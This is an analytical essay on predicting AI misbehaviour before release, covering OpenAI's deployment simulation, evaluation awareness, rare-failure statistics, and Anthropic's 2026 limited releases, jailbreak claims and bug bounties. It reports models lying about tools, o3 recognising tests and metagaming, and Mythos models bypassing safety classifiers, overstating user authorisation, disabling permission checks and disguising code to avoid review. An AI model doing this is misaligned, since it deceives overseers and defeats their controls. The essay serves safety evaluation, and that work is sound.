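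A GPT-5 model graded both before and after release, so the comparison tests whether a forecast matches the rate the same grader later finds, which may differ from the true rate. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Half of the forecasts across all the releases were within a factor of 1.5 of the later rate, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the later rate was 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be between about 6.7 and 15 per 100,000.

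The researchers also checked whether simulation could predict which behaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with difficult prompts that OpenAI already used before releases, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

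This comparison slightly overstates simulation's advantage. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. The difficult prompts never drew extremist content out of any version, so they predicted no change each time, which accounts for three of their six misses. That is a real weakness in the prompts, but in the other ten cases simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven.

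A much simpler alternative to simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall when the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts they later observed. If neither method were better, chance would produce an average score at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66).

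Simulation was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in 8 of 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 where it changed by less. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
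| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools more than tripled, and simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The last row shows the worst failure, which was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

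A few behaviours decide the overall score. Without fabricated facts, for instance, the average would have favoured simulation.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of two or more, and all five were too low. The largest overestimate was by a factor of about 1.5. The most serious errors would therefore have made a developer relying on these forecasts less cautious than it should have been. One release isn't enough to establish a general tendency. OpenAI discovered these errors by releasing GPT-5.4 widely and measuring the rates again.

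The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered the forecasts described above. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first set, which did not significantly beat forecasts based on the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or on the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

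The April forecasts clearly beat the estimates from the difficult prompts at first (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake in how they had turned the difficult prompts into estimates, and correcting it made the April forecasts' advantage less clear (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't count the final result as confirmation.

### Simulation errors and changed prompts

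A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was out and then had it replay its own users' conversations. This gave them three rates for each behaviour:

- *F*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying to GPT-5.2's users in simulation
- *S*, from GPT-5.4 replying to its own users' prompts in simulation
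- *R*, the rate in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

The total error is then the product of two parts:

*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

*F*/*S* reflects only the change in prompts, and *S*/*R* only the difference between simulation and reality. If *F* is 10, *S* is 20 and *R* is 40, each accounts for a factor of two. If *R* were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right.

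The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type. But the figure of 2.5 comes from one step between two similar, publicly available models. It doesn't show how much prompts would change if a model gained a striking new ability, or if a developer gave everyone access to a model that only vetted customers had used.

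Prompts also change while a model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions, which may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations.

Simulation is harder still for agents because they use software tools, and a developer can't let an untested agent send real emails or delete real files to see whether it would do harm. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model generate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once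 the model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

### Whose conversations the developer replays

OpenAI replayed only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. It also left out traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding product Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

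The researchers made the same exclusions when they checked the forecasts after release, so their results show that conversations from this group predict what happens later in the same group. Someone who wants help with a crime may well prefer a temporary chat, and would then be missing from both the forecast and the check.

Limited access makes this problem much worse, because if only vetted customers could use the earlier model, all the replayed prompts come from them. Suppose a new model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations about a personal crisis and never fails otherwise. If such conversations make up 1% of the public's use and 0.01% of vetted customers' use, the failure rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations for the public and 0.1 per 100,000 for the customers. A developer that replays its customers' conversations will forecast 0.1. If it then releases the model to the same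 customers and counts failures again, it will find about 0.1 and conclude that its forecast was accurate. This final step of the method is meant to expose errors, but it would not reveal that the forecast is a hundred times too low for the public.

A developer with an older model open to the public is in a far better position. It can take the public's conversations with the older model and replay them internally on a restricted model, and so learn how the restricted model would treat a teenager in distress without letting any teenager use it. For failures, this is a good answer to the argument that a cautious developer never discovers its mistake. The evidence is inexpensive to gather, puts no outsider at risk and comes from the people who lack access to the restricted model.

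Replay works less well for misuse. The old conversations contain only what people tried with a weaker model, and few people will have asked a chatbot to break into a hospital if they knew it couldn't. If the public made 20 misuse attempts per 100,000 conversations with the old model, and the new model would comply with 5% of them, replay gives a misuse rate of 1 per 100,000. If the new model's abilities attracted 200 attempts instead, and it complied at the same rate, the true rate would be 10 per 100,000. Replay also stops after one reply. Longer simulations did not improve the researchers' estimates much in early experiments, but attackers often rephrase a refused request and try again.

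Developers and outside researchers who have no private logs can use published conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users donated in return for free access to older OpenAI models. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates of real-world rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

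That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but the errors vary widely around the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that matter most when a model works as an agent, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and in 3% of the sample the user only said hello. People who knew that strangers would read their conversations may also have avoided sensitive subjects, and people planning crimes had a reason not to take part.

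Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This might mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it might equally mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults.

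### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations can also reduce the effect of evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently because of it. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

OpenAI found evidence of this when it examined the chain of thought of its o3 model, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. On tests of whether it would deceive people or break rules, o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and these thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. During one stretch of training, the share of such tests on which o3 made these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training didn't include tests of this kind.

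The deployment simulation researchers used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for metagaming, which is any reasoning that goes beyond the task itself to how somebody might grade or monitor the model.

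| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentioned being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people doing homework or seeing what the model could do. It recognised the traditional tests largely from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

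These figures show that simulated conversations look much like real ones to GPT-5.2, and that traditional tests don't. They don't prove that a model would behave identically in simulated and real conversations. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

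A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. One of OpenAI's tests tempted o3 to falsify a log. Late in a stage of training that focused on capabilities, before any safety training, the model metagamed in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released model, those rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. The later training may have taught the model to be honest, or to keep metagaming out of its written reasoning. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the two apart.

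The problem has become more serious in newer models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, concluded that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news site Transformer. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could weaken deployment simulation, because that method's graders read the chain of thought when they look for dishonesty. On WildChat, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference.

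OpenAI suggests that a model working for a customer with strict data-retention rules could infer that nobody is keeping a log, and behave worse as a result. If so, the failure rate would be highest in the conversations that the developer is least able to read. This is only a possibility so far. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, and none of those replies showed that the model knew where it was deployed.

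### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure, because the failure may not occur in the sample. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* representative trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So a developer that sees no failures in *n* such trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The upper bound is about 3 per 100,000 after 100,000 trials without a failure, and about 3 per million after a million.

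Even when such a bound is low, it can allow many failures once the model is widely used. If a developer expects a billion conversations, a million trials without a failure can only rule out a total above about 3,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million trials, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. The developer would need about 30 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

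OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, and 37% of samples that size contain none.

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of takes more than one case, because a reviewer has to notice a pattern. OpenAI's researchers assumed that their automated search would always notice a new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. In samples of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 occurs 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. The researchers found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so they concluded that any new misbehaviour was probably rarer than that rate. The assumption about the search is the weak point, because the main evidence for it is that the search would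 have caught calculator hacking, a relatively common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1.

The 3/*n* rule has similar weak points, because it assumes that the developer recognises every failure and that the trials are representative. If the developer's grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises to 5/*n*. A million failure-free trials on vetted customers' prompts put no upper bound on the failure rate among the public.

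A developer can look for rare failures more efficiently by sampling conversations on dangerous subjects more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations concern medicines, and the developer runs a million trials on those alone without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per million for conversations about medicines, so failures of this kind occur in at most 3 per 100 million conversations overall. Getting the same bound from random conversations would take 100 million trials. But the other 99% of conversations remain untested, so the bound covers the total failure rate only if the developer is right that failures occur almost entirely in conversations about medicines.

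### Learning from near misses

Even when a test produces no failures, some prompts come closer to causing one than others. AI models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses today might succeed on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences between prompts to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal.

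They measure each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, in which the scores lie close to a straight line:

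ln(1/*n*) = *aψₙ* + *b*

Here *ψₙ* is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to values of *n* much larger than the number of prompts tested.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 4.5 at 10,000 prompts, about 3.4 at 100,000 and about 2.5 at a million. The worst prompt in a million would succeed about once in 340 attempts, even though the most effective prompt in the test succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

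Small probabilities also add up. If *n* people each send one prompt, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, this comes to about 63%, even though no single prompt is dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

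The extreme-value method's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

The extreme-value method tends to overestimate the danger, whereas the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 simulation were underestimates. A developer that fears a catastrophe would probably prefer an overestimate, but if an overestimate kept a safe model restricted, the error could go uncorrected.

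In most of these experiments, only one specific sentence counted as a harmful answer, because calculating its probability takes little compute. Real answers can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

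The method assumes that the prompts people send after release come from the same source as the test prompts, and that nobody changes their prompts in response to the model's answers. Neither assumption fits a determined attacker. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They think the trend would continue to billions of prompts, which may be true, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive.

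These assumptions also limit what a developer can learn from vetted customers. With 1,000 prompts from bank engineers, it could forecast the worst prompt that a million bank engineers would send. But the public's prompts might lie on a different line, which the developer could not work out from the engineers' prompts.

Researchers have since found ways to measure how likely a given prompt is to produce a harmful answer with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which generates harmful answers more often than the model normally would, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with a less safe version of itself to estimate how often the original model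 shows rare harmful behaviour. This took a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. With methods like these, a developer could test many more prompts for the same money, but it would still have to know which prompts the public would send.

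## What the limited releases of 2026 revealed

When a developer opens a restricted model to the public, it can compare the prompts it expected with the ones people actually send. Several developers restricted access to powerful models in 2026, and some later widened it. Anthropic's case is the best documented. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public.

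### Mythos Preview under limited access

Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations to join the original 50 or so. Amazon's cloud business also offered the model to organisations on an initial allow-list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority.

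In its system card for Mythos Preview (a published account of a model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic attributed the restriction to a large increase in capabilities and said its findings would inform the release of later models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that wider access was to depend on whether the company could build sufficient safeguards. Anthropic therefore seems to have believed that the public would do serious harm with the model if it were released with the safeguards it had in April. Neither statement quantifies that belief, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether it was wrong, or by how much.

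For two months Anthropic could watch what skilled defenders did with the model. The partners' classifiers didn't block anything, so the company could also see which legitimate security work they would have flagged. It could not see how many strangers would try to use the model to break into someone else's computers.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released one new model in two forms on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that vetted partners received Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted, and that Fable 5, which had new classifiers, was released to everyone. When a classifier fires in Claude's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

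Access and safeguards thus changed on the same day. Anthropic has now observed vetted users with light safeguards and the public with strict ones. In April it was cautious about giving the public access with weaker safeguards, and it has never released a Mythos-class model that way. A very low misuse rate for Fable 5 would suggest that the new classifiers work, but it wouldn't show whether the April restriction had been necessary.

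The company can count attempts at misuse of Fable 5, because harmful requests from the public now reach its servers. But people who know that Fable 5 passes hacking questions to a weaker model have less reason to ask them, so the count would probably underestimate how many attempts a version without the classifiers would receive.

The classifiers worked well against users who didn't try to evade them. One test gives a model up to 300 turns to build attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions (99.3%), but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model may already have done some of the work. Attackers who try to hide are a harder case, and Anthropic relied on testers for that.

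### What the bug bounty tested

At launch, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak lets someone use a model as if its safeguards weren't there, while a narrow one works only on particular tasks.

According to the system card, people spent the thousand hours in a public contest attacking Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic had added safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The announcement mentioned those hours in a passage about Fable 5's classifiers, so a reader would naturally assume that the attacks were on Fable 5. A smaller private contest did use Fable 5. Anthropic also hired testers, including a company called Trajectory Labs, and built an automated attacker.

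| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | five days to adapt one method to the launch version | exploited a Firefox flaw |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | completed 5% of short tasks |

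A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours averages one every 36 seconds, so most were probably quick. Anthropic's figure of "on the order of" 1,000 hours is an estimate rather than a timed record.

The private bounty is more directly relevant but much smaller. None of its 2,000 submissions succeeded, so the 3/*n* rule can at best put the success rate below about 0.15% per submission, which means a persistent attacker might still get through.

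Anthropic listed further weaknesses in its evidence. Participants had no access to the programming interface, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with those models' ordinary safeguards. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic doubts that the 5% indicates a serious weakness.

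The company expected the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and never claimed that they were unbreakable. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made partial progress towards a general bypass in about two days.

### Claims of jailbreaks after launch

Outsiders soon said that they had broken Fable 5. The claims vary a lot in quality, and none shows a universal jailbreak.

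The most prominent jailbreak claim came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of answers about explosives, hacking and other subjects. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also argued that getting a model past its own refusals leaves the separate classifiers in place. The distinction is fair, but the company was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek cites no independent expert who examined the outputs.

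0DIN, which runs a bug bounty and sells tools for scanning AI systems, made a more systematic claim. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Fable 5 on the first day. The same catalogue had 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks made the model do, or how dangerous the answers were. One of Anthropic's outside testers had tried 30 public jailbreaks with single harmful requests about hacking, and Fable 5 complied with none. Both results could be right if 0DIN's jailbreaks mostly worked on subjects that the new classifiers didn't cover.

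Researchers at Amazon had the strongest evidence. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic accepted that the method worked. But its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the researchers' report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

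These reports did not disprove the bounty's narrow claim, but Amazon showed that the testers had missed at least one minor bypass. Anthropic could have learned this without a public release by asking Amazon, which was already a Glasswing partner, to attack Fable 5 before launch.

### The suspension by government order

Three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to both new models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

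Somebody who looked only at the access policy might conclude that Anthropic had discovered its model was more dangerous than it thought. The company's stated view was the reverse. According to Axios, Anthropic officials told the administration that the reported jailbreak was relatively simple and did not demonstrate a flaw in the safety systems. (Hall blames the order on Pliny's viral jailbreak, but Axios and Anthropic both trace it to Amazon's report.)

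The order also interrupted the collection of evidence about misuse. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no sign of people getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, but the public had had the model for a few days at most. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand experts for several days, so a review that early was likely to find no such misuse whether or not the safeguards would hold for a year.

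Anthropic learned about Amazon's technique and trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The company considered the bypass minor and tightened its safeguards after pressure from a government that evidently took it more seriously, so the new classifier is poor evidence that Anthropic's own estimate of misuse had risen.

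### Blocked biology questions

Users complained instead that Fable 5 was blocking harmless requests. Some said after its return that even basic biology questions triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

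This makes over-blocking a weak example of a mistaken belief. Anthropic feared a catastrophe and its classifier was imprecise, so it accepted blocking some legitimate questions from biologists. It hadn't concluded that people asking about their blood tests were dangerous.

The published figures made it easy to underestimate how much the fallbacks annoyed users. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. A biology student could have been switched to Opus 4.8 in nearly every session without changing that average much. The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the programming interface, and 0.49% in Claude's own app. That test counted how often the model declined to engage, so it presumably did not count a question as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it,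 even though the user got the weaker model.

The limited release could hardly have revealed the problem, because Mythos Preview's partners used a version whose classifiers didn't block anything. The partners were also there to find software flaws, though someone at a bank might occasionally have asked about a cholesterol result. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the problem from two more years with the same partners under the same arrangement.

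A developer can also test a new classifier before launch by running it on the public's old conversations with a weaker model, as OpenAI replays conversations to predict failures. If the classifier blocks nearly every question about symptoms or homework, the developer knows roughly how many people it will frustrate. This works better for false alarms than for misuse, since people ask much the same questions about their health whichever model they use.

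On 7 August Anthropic announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company says it checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous research, but it doesn't give before-and-after figures for how much harmful content the classifier misses. Without them, readers can't tell how much safety, if any, Anthropic gave up to interrupt users less often.

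### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic got feedback much faster on a safeguard aimed at people building rival AI systems. At first, Fable 5 deliberately gave these people weaker help without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to openly hand such requests to an Opus model, as its other safeguards did.

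This is also one of the few cases in which a developer published a forecast. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected, which may explain why such a small percentage caused so much anger. (They may well have been heavier users than average, in which case the share would be lower.)

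Nobody knows whether the 0.03% estimate was right, because Anthropic replaced the safeguard two days after launch. The critics objected to a tool that might hold back without telling users, not to the number, and a better estimate would not have satisfied them.

### Why safeguards loosened later

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut false alarms in cybersecurity by a further 60%. Anthropic says this was partly because it now let the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In April, it had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because that model could find and exploit such flaws.

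Anthropic may have made this change because other models had improved, rather than because it discovered that it had been too cautious. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, the company said it wanted to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. As those models improve, fewer flaws fall into that category, so Anthropic can relax its safeguards without learning anything new about its users.

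Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also measures danger relative to what other tools can do. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been rated severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Mythos itself remains restricted. The November version of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is available to vetted organisations, which can apply through separate programmes for security teams and life scientists. Taking applications brings in users Anthropic would not have thought to invite, so it gets somewhat broader evidence than it would from a list of partners. That evidence still can't show what an anonymous user would do with the same safeguards lifted.

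### OpenAI's and Google's restricted models

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the US government had approved, and on 9 July it released the model to the public. The four-premise argument about a cautious developer begins with a developer that sets access according to its own belief about misuse. In this case the government helped choose the users, so neither the restriction nor its end reliably shows what OpenAI believed.

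Officials presumably want trustworthy users as much as developers do, so a release limited to partners the government approves would leave out the same kinds of people as one limited by the developer. Having the government choose the partners instead of the developer would be statistically useful if it had picked them at random.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted its advanced cyber features, while Google restricted the launch of Gemini 4 Argon itself. OpenAI can therefore observe how the public uses the rest of Astra and count the requests for hacking help that it refuses, although people may stop asking once they expect a refusal. During its restricted launch, Google can observe only the users it admits.

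The split between public and specialist models seems to have lasted into November, when Anthropic compared its models with GPT-6 Cyber on a hacking test. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published misuse rates from before and after a change in access to these models. The launches therefore show what risks the companies were willing to take, but so far they show very little about whether the companies had correctly judged how the public would use the models.

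### Failures that appeared without the public

Developers can observe serious failures even when access to a model is limited. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed such failures by a model designed for long tasks, which it had deployed only inside the company. Narrow access therefore doesn't always make a developer overconfident about failures.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 likewise reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched further agents with permission checks disabled. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The earlier system card for Mythos 5 lists among that model's shortcomings a case in which it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

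Employees are well placed to find cases where agents exceed their authority, because they give a model long tasks and real permissions. Most members of the public give it shorter tasks, so the failure rate could easily be higher inside the company than outside. A developer that applied its internal rate to all users would then be too cautious about this kind of failure.

The same employees rarely bring the model a personal crisis. Before launch, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on invented conversations that its engineers and security partners were unlikely to have, and found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected this in its app by changing the model's standing instructions. Such tests are an easy substitute for public access when somebody has thought to test for the failure.

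### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI was also temporarily cautious with GPT-2, an earlier text-generating model, publishing smaller versions before the largest. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi recalls that OpenAI did this as a general precaution, because it didn't know what the model could do or what the effects would be. He thinks the worry was reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. He sees Mythos Preview as different because Anthropic had found specific, dangerous abilities.

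OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 to everyone, so fears about the model could be compared with what happened, but nobody could count misuse on other people's computers. The judgment that GPT-2 was harmless is based on years without conspicuous damage, which is decent evidence that it caused no catastrophe but poor evidence that it wasn't used for small-scale spam. The outcome also can't prove that an immediate release would have gone equally well, since the delay gave people nine months to prepare.

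### Reading beliefs from release decisions

We would need to know what a developer believed beforehand to tell whether limited access left it with a false belief. Developers say that a model is too dangerous for general release, or that its safeguards are now robust, but they seldom say how many attempts at misuse they expect per 100,000 conversations or what share they expect to succeed. Without those numbers, almost any later result can look like a success, because little misuse can be taken as evidence that the safeguards worked and a lot of misuse as evidence that the caution was justified.

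The forecasts that Anthropic did publish mostly concern its own safeguards. At launch it expected harmless requests to trigger a fallback less often over time. This happened for biology in August, after the June classifier had temporarily increased such fallbacks for programmers. But Anthropic controls how sensitive its classifiers are, so it could partly fulfill this prediction by adjusting them. Its expectation that the safeguards would withstand several days of expert attack is a better test, because the result also depends on the attackers. As of 30 June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, although the public had had no access for most of that month.

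The limited releases also had no comparison group. Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public in April with the safeguards of the time, so we can't observe how much harm the restriction prevented. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google wouldn't isolate the restriction's effect, because their models, customers and safeguards all differ, and rivals' releases in the meantime change how much an attacker gains from any one model.

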